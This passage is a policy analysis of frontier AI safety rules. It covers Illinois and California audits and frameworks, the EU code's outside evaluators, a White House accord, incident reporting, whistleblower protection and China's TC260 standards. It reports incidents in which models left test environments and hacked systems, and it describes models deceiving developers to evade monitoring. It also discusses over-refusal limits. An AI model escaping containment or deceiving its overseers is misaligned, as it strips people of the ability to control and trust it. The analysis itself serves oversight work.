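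Because the audit also covers false statements, it could be more useful than a check of paperwork. If a company has announced that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor has a reason to ask for the test results behind the claim. A false statement doesn't break the law if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and must describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

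The law doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit. For companies that already qualify, the duties to hire an auditor and to publish a framework begin on the same day, so an auditor working early in 2028 would have very little conduct to examine. Skipping the audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company covered. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

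### The EU code's outside evaluators

Companies that sign the EU code must test their models themselves and also have independent external evaluators test them. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. The company must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyze their prompts or the model's answers without their permission, because it could use the test questions to train its next model to do well on them.

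A company is exempt from outside evaluation if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no competent evaluator would accept. The main protection against this is that a company without outside evaluators must explain to the AI Office, in its model report, why an exemption applied. If outside evaluators took part, the model report must include any available reports from them.

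The code's first draft, in November 2024, called in general terms for independent experts to assess models before and after release. The third draft, in March 2025, required outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final code requires only the model evaluations. An outside evaluator can therefore report that a model is good at hacking without judging whether the company's safeguards make the overall risk acceptable.

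After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again except for similarly safe ones. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. The requirement for outside audits of company conduct is weaker. Signatories must arrange internal checks on their risk management, but external ones only "as appropriate".

### The White House Accord

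The newest audit commitment in the United States is not a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

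- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

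The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. It aims in part to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each company can choose either an evaluator, who could test for this directly, or an auditor, who could check whether the company's alarms and records work.

The signatories did not agree on dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

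The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They could spend that month advising on the standards, but they would then be partly auditing their own work. Their role is also unclear. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the companies as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like ongoing monitoring than an audit.

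The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the December deadline breaks its promise without violating any regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

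A signatory could promise in its SB 53 framework that an outside auditor would examine its controls every year. It would then risk a penalty in California if it broke that promise.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois can let companies comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act, but only if the federal document requires equivalent independent audits and incident reporting.

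### Scarce auditors, pay and secrecy

California's plan to wait until 2030 reflected a shortage of auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still conclude that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them or soon join one. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

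Supporters of audits can reply that auditing firms have little reason to train specialists until somebody has to hire them. Auditors would also have few clients, since the Illinois duty covers only large frontier developers. An accounting firm with experience hiring or contracting with technical experts could qualify as an auditor in Illinois. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give auditors some practice.

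The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the results, but an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state could have weakened that incentive by choosing the auditors itself and charging the companies for them. It already plans to divide the cost of administering the act among large developers. The Illinois act's civil penalties for audit failures apply only to developers, whereas SB 1047 would have made it unlawful for auditors to knowingly misrepresent their findings.

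Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but lets developers restrict copying and note-taking or require auditors to read documents on the premises. Companies have good reasons for these limits, because an auditor's notes could help a competitor or a thief. However, an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later. The audit report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which should give readers some idea of the basis for its conclusions.

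Protections for what happens to the findings are weaker. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the whole audit report. The Illinois act provides for access "with redactions", but also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to have some. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have barred developers from preventing outside assessors from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, but the enacted law protects only certain employees.

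### Auditing a vague plan

Generally accepted auditing standards cover how an auditor should gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how long a developer should test a model for hacking ability or how good its filters must be. In Illinois, the auditor has to take most of those requirements from the developer's own framework, which may be vague.

Suppose a company's framework promises "appropriate testing for cyber risks before major releases". In March the company releases a model after two days of testing, in which the model completed 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks. In June it releases an update that it calls minor, without testing it first. A test in July shows that the updated model completes 46 percent of the same tasks.

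An auditor could tell from the records that staff tested the March model for two days, that senior managers saw the results, and that nobody tested the June update before release. The auditor could also look for internal documents that make the promise more precise. If the staff manual defines a major release as one that follows more than a month of additional training, and the June update had two months, the company has probably broken its commitment.

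Without such a document, the auditor could not show that the company broke its promise. The framework sets no minimum testing period, though two days may seem too short, and the company can argue that the June update wasn't major. The auditor would most likely report substantial compliance and recommend defining the terms. People who read only the summary might mistake this for a finding that the model is safe.

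The auditor could find a violation in two other ways. First, the Illinois framework must describe how the company defines its danger thresholds and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and the auditor could report it if these were missing. Second, if the company had advertised that it tests every version before release, the June update would make that statement false.

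SB 1047 would have required protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to check, so an auditor could have reported the use of the word "appropriate" in a protocol as a failure to comply. The Illinois act has no such requirement.

If the framework had included a promise to test for at least ten working days before releasing any version with more than a month of additional training, the auditor could report a clear violation in June. But an evaluator would still need to determine whether ten days is enough and whether a model that completes 46 percent of the tasks is safe to release.

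## Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection

The measures that became law in the United States are mostly about disclosing information. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also protect some employees who report dangers, and Illinois requires an outside audit. The laws impose these duties directly, but for most safeguards, such as securing model weights, they only require the safety plan to address the topic.

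### The ten topics in California's framework

SB 53 calls the plan a frontier AI framework. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires the framework to describe how a large developer approaches:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
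- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
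- setting up internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Several of these topics were duties in SB 1047. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to "implement appropriate safeguards", while SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach "applying mitigations". SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether the safeguards were good enough, whereas under SB 53 a court can consider only whether the company described its approach and followed it.

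Requirements for internal governance changed in the same way. SB 1047 required developers to make sure staff followed the safety protocol as written, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A company that left each product team to check its own work would have breached SB 1047, but it can comply with SB 53 by describing that arrangement in its framework.

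The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could admit to doing nothing about a topic, though few companies would want to publish such an admission. The law is less clear on this point, because a company that applies no safeguards arguably has no approach to describe.

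### What remains binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework that only the safety team will use a new model until testing is complete, but gives the model to all its engineers a week before testing ends, it has broken the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

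The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview, because it isn't limited to official documents. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

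Companies can change their promises, however. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and explain the change almost a month later. The law does not specify whether the old version binds the company until then. Nobody has to approve the justification, though a change made just before a major release would probably attract attention.

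Companies can also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full protocol on request. SB 53 has no such clause, though an attorney general investigating a violation could probably obtain the document by subpoena.

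SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents and avoid false statements, but its civil penalty clause applies only to large ones. If a company with less than $500 million in revenue hides an incident, the state would have to rely on some other law to penalize it. New York and Illinois copied the wording of the penalty clause.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois also copied California's ten topics. The table shows the main differences apart from the Illinois audit.

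| Subject | California | New York (2026 text) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the company "handles" each topic | As California |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
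| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |
| Company registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the California and New York frameworks identical. They cover the same topics, but New York requires more detail. A sentence such as "we protect our weights with industry-leading security" might pass in California as a description of a company's approach, but it would be hard to defend in New York as a detailed account of how the company handles security. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups had thanked the state's legislators for amending the level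 of detail that SB 53 required.

New York's new office may matter more than the act's wording. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. It could probably require a company to disclose how many days it spends testing a model, but probably not to test for ten days, because the act sets no testing standard.

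Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so the office may use its powers actively. New York's act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although the firm describes the fines as "starting at $1 million".

A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar system.

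New York and Illinois also copied California's requirement for quarterly confidential summaries of internal-use risks, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. Illinois requires the public summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

### Which incidents count

SB 1047 required developers to report any of four kinds of event if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm":

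- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used a similar list. An event could qualify under either text before anyone was hurt.

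The three state laws now use a narrower list of "critical safety incidents":

- unauthorized access to the weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model using deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

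Only the last kind of incident can qualify without causing harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. California's committee listed the change among amendments made to address opposition, and described it as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change reduces the number of reports, but it also excludes most near misses, which are often the best chance to fix a problem before it hurts anyone.

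The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models left a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, shows how the reporting rules in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because the models acted without human direction and their escape was evidence of greater risk. Unless someone was injured, SB 53 requires a report only if the models deceived OpenAI, and breaking out through a software flaw is not necessarily deception.

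The EU code covers a broader range of harm. Its reportable incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of model weights.

### Who is told, and how quickly

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to notify the attorney general after learning of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. New York's June 2025 bill also set a 72-hour limit for notifying the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

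SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added this shorter limit in an earlier round of amendments. New York's 2026 text and the Illinois act have the same 24-hour rule but a general limit of 72 hours.

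New York and Illinois start the 72-hour reporting period differently. In Illinois, it starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, it starts either then or at "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". A company that becomes suspicious on Monday but finishes its investigation on Friday might argue that New York's period started on Friday. The office could settle this in its rules.

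The EU code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office according to the type of incident. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

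The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The American state laws allow but do not require companies to amend a report.

All three states exempt these reports from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the states don't have to review those reports.

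### A theft discovered on Monday at 09:00

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's security team confirms at 09:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The model could substantially help someone carry out a destructive cyberattack. In the first version, nobody has used the stolen copy yet. In the second, the company learns at the same time that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died as a result.

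The table gives each text's deadline, as if SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were in force. Days are calendar days.

| Text | Nobody hurt | A patient has died |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 |
| SB 53 | No report required | Tuesday, March 16 |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | No report required | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 |
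| Illinois | No report required | Thursday, March 4, 09:00 |
| EU code | Saturday, March 6 | Saturday, March 6, or Wednesday, March 3, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have required a company to report the theft of a model if the theft itself increased the risk of critical harm. The company could have argued that it didn't have to report the theft of a model too weak to help much with an attack.

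All three state laws require the company to warn an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday, March 2, if the thieves in the second case are likely to attack another hospital soon. But this rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the theft in the first case isn't yet such an incident because it hasn't injured anyone. Read literally, the laws therefore don't require a warning in the first case, even if the company knows that the thieves plan to attack a hospital that night. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but a rule about imminent danger should cover this case.

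### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a danger long before it becomes a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a developer was violating its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection.

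SB 53's main whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a violation of the act, or a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The danger can come from a frontier developer's smaller models as well as its frontier models. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but this protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

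A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update them every month on what it has done. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but it must not share a report with anyone accused in it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof to the company helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone.

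Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower section during the final amendments. The committee noted that the section would therefore not protect outside red-teamers and auditors, although they may be the first to find a dangerous capability. SB 53 protects a safety team employee who reports a problem to the attorney general, but not a contractor who reports the same problem.

Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. An engineer on a product team could use it to report that the company had broken its own framework. But if the company followed a weak framework and released a dangerous model, the engineer might have no violation to report. This gap partly answers the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which argued in a joint letter that existing law already covered AI safety. They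 also called "specific and substantial danger" subjective, particularly in a field where researchers disagree about what is risky.

Illinois protects the same group of employees for the same kinds of disclosure, and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But the text that the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and attorney's fees. It also rules out private lawsuits under the act and doesn't list retaliation among the violations that lead to a civil penalty. An employee fired for a disclosure would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

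An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a whistleblower section protecting employees and contractors, but legislators removed it before they passed the bill in June 2025. Morrison Foerster points out that the 2026 text doesn't restore it. However, New York's general labor law already protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

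### Why companies accepted these measures

These measures cost companies little because the largest ones already did much of what the laws require. In a letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many competitors already followed. An incident report needs only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. By comparison, defending weights against a well-funded attacker requires staff and hardware, and a ban on releasing a model could lose a company months of sales.

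The laws also offered a commercial advantage to companies that already published safety plans. Anthropic warned that without the laws, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A legal duty makes such cuts harder for Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

Keeping security details and test results secret was a greater concern than cost. To protect this information, the laws allow redactions, call for summaries rather than complete results, and keep incident reports out of public records.

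Despite these concessions, the three business groups still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They argued that quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and that hackers might steal them from the state. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection is weak because SB 53 lets a company report what it knows and amend the report later.

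### When the plan is weak

All three laws depend heavily on what companies choose to promise. A company's framework might define a dangerous model as one that can complete 60 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and promise only that the chief executive will "consider additional safeguards" for any such model. If the company's next model completes 70 percent, the chief executive could briefly consider more safeguards, reject them because of the cost, and release the model without breaking that promise.

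The company complies with SB 53 if its framework covers the ten topics and it publishes an honest summary of the test. New York's office could demand a more detailed account of the decision but probably couldn't reverse it. The company must report an incident only once the model causes sufficient harm or deceives its developer.

SB 53 would still protect an employee on the safety team from retaliation for telling California's attorney general that the release was a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the attorney general would have no violation of SB 53 to penalize and no power under it to stop the release. The attorney general could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, which might have other powers or create new ones.

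## China's framework and technical standards

China's technical standards set the same safety targets for every company, down to the number of test questions and the percentage of answers that must be acceptable, while American state laws let each company set its own. The Chinese targets mostly concern chatbot outputs and training data. China addresses weapons and loss of control mainly in a separate framework, which only makes recommendations.

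### What is binding and what is not

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. This registration is often translated as "filing".

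China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization, describes the revision as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. According to Concordia, the government prefers adding AI provisions to existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

The technical standards come from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which works under the CAC. In February 2024 it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" in GB/T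 means a standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But both documents support the registration process, and under TC260-003, providers are to submit a safety assessment based on its requirements when they register.

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. The framework covers many more risks than the standards do, but a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it.

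### The first two versions of the framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on September 9, 2024, and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Both versions have the same basic structure, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. They set out principles, classify risks, list technical measures to address those risks and give safety guidelines. The framework also recommends management measures, many of them for regulators, such as setting up a national system for assessing AI safety.

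Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, and those arising from its use. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, it already mentioned extreme dangers such as access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, as well as AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control.

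Version 2.0 added a third group of risks, covering wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use. It also reorganized the guidelines by stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy AI should check outside tools for security flaws. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

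The instructions are more useful for some risks than for others. The table shows three pairings of risks and measures in version 2.0, as described in the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

| Risk | Technical measure |
|---|---|
| Extremists and terrorists use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | Keep sensitive data in these fields out of the training data |
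| Flaws in open-source models spread to the systems built on them, and criminals find it easier to train "malicious models" | Strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from these models |
| Humans lose control of an advanced system | Provide ways to intervene in extreme situations |

The framework's measure against weapons misuse is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This is specific enough for a developer to follow, and it can still help after someone downloads the weights. But the framework suggests that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. Filtering would not stop a model from finding a dangerous document that way.

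The measure for open-source models deals with accidental flaws and does little about criminals who deliberately retrain a model. Sheehan and Singer call the measure unsatisfying, but they consider version 2.0 important because it was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Training compute, the usual test in American laws, is not a factor. The framework calls on regulators in fields such as finance and health care to adapt the levels to their sectors. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 began looking for organizations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

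### Circuit breakers and one-click control

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governance principles. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also starts with loss of control and recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

The framework's closest equivalent to a Western shutdown clause recommends "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote. A circuit breaker suggests an automatic cutoff, while one-click control suggests that a person decides. Neither phrase makes clear how much has to stop. If a bank used an AI agent to make payments, a button that disconnected the agent from the payment system might count as one-click control, even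 though the model would keep running.

Some Chinese experts regard these additions as a major change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policymaking.

Officials may still not treat loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked this risk as a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The state's binding rules have mostly concerned politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect such content to remain the priority.

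### The numerical checklist

The two technical standards are very different from the framework. They list 31 risks and define an acceptable answer as one that contains none of them. TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 use nearly the same numbers:

| What the provider prepares or checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Updated weekly |
| Question bank for testing the model's answers | 2,000 questions | Updated monthly |
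| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 random questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 random questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 random questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
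| Questions the model should answer | 300 random questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The 2024 document requires two separate software checks of the model's answers, one with keywords and one with classification models. The 2025 standard combines them and applies the 4,000-item check separately to text, images, audio and video. Both documents bar providers from using a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

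A provider's question bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, violent or discriminatory risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These quotas account for 1,130 of the 2,000 required questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Similar quotas account for 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords.

TC260-003 uses the word "should" for the minimum sizes of the question banks and keyword list, which makes those sizes recommendations. A provider would not fail the assessment for having only 1,800 test questions. The pass rates, however, are requirements. The 2025 standard, which ranks higher than TC260-003, includes only one figure from the table in its main text, the 90 percent pass rate for answers. The others are in an appendix labeled "for reference".

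The 2025 standard also relaxes some fixed rules. Under the 2024 document, providers are to take measures such as suspending service when a user enters prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number and announce it to users. It also omits the earlier rule that anyone who builds a service on another company's model must use a registered one.

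TC260-003 also lets a provider substitute a different measure if the provider explains it in detail and proves that it has "the same safety effect". The assessment must still record that the provider did not conform to the original requirement, so the overall result is that the provider partially met the requirements. The document does not specify whether that result is enough for registration, which leaves the regulator some discretion.

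### A chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company wants to register a Chinese-language chatbot that it trained on 50 million documents. It has prepared a list of 10,000 keywords, a bank of 2,000 test questions and two refusal banks of 500 questions each.

The company starts with the training data. Its staff read 4,000 randomly chosen documents and find prohibited content in 128 of them, so 96.8 percent are acceptable. Its software then checks 5 million documents and flags 80,000, leaving 98.4 percent unflagged. The data passes both checks.

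Next, the company asks the chatbot 1,000 questions from the main bank, and staff find 924 of the answers acceptable. Software checks the answers to another random sample of 1,000 questions and accepts 937. The pass mark is 900, so the chatbot passes again.

The chatbot also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, six more than required. However, it fails this part of the assessment because it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15.

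The company retrains the chatbot to refuse less often and repeats the tests. It now refuses only 14 of the questions it should answer and still refuses 286 of those it shouldn't. Its scores on the main bank fall to 908 and 921, but it passes every test.

The standard limits both missed and unnecessary refusals, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. The questions that a general-purpose chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, culture, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoided these subjects would probably fail. This pushes companies to provide approved answers to political questions instead of refusing them. A limit on unnecessary refusals could also be useful in a law about biological weapons, where overcautious filters can hinder medical research.

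The main weakness of the arithmetic is that good answers on one subject can compensate for bad answers on another, because neither document sets a separate minimum pass rate for each risk. A random sample of 1,000 questions from this company's bank might contain 25 about promoting terrorism. If the chatbot answered all 25 unacceptably, it could still pass with 900 good answers to the other 975 questions.

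A chatbot can also pass by luck. Suppose it would refuse 30 of the 500 questions in the bank that it should answer. Its true refusal rate is 6 percent, above the 5 percent limit, but a random sample of 300 would show a rate of 5 percent or less about one time in six. A provider may carry out the assessment itself, and the testing rules do not limit how many samples it can draw, so a dishonest provider could keep drawing samples until one passed. TC260-003 does require managers, including the company's legal representative, to sign the report of an in-house assessment, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible for cheating.

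### Frontier risks outside the test

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical information, where mistakes can do more damage.

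A request for help with a biological weapon could fall under terrorism or national security, but a company could fill its quotas for both without asking any questions about pathogens. The standards do not require an uplift study or tests of whether a model can hack into a network or might resist human control.

The tests have one advantage over testing the finished product. A company cannot rely on an output filter to remove bad answers, because both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. But the standards do not require testers to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, as the EU code's rules on elicitation may. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would therefore pass if it refused to.

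The 2025 standard contains a few security measures, including regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden ways to manipulate a model. Providers must also separate the systems used for training from those that serve users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. This separation could make the model's weights harder to steal, but the standard does not list weight theft as a risk or specify any attacker the protections should stop.

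The 2024 document mentioned frontier risks. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also named malware and biological and chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so providers did not have to report what they had done about these dangers. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage.

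TC260's guidelines on emergencies have a similar gap. Concordia AI noted that they did not explicitly address frontier risks. The committee published the guidelines a week after version 2.0 of the framework, to help organizations classify and respond to AI security incidents.

### Version 3.0 and other work on frontier risks

The framework has continued to give frontier risks more attention. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance.

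Its preface describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. In it, TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out at scale, and that online dangers are increasingly spreading to the physical world. TC260 also calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves, because the technology might develop faster than people can predict or control.

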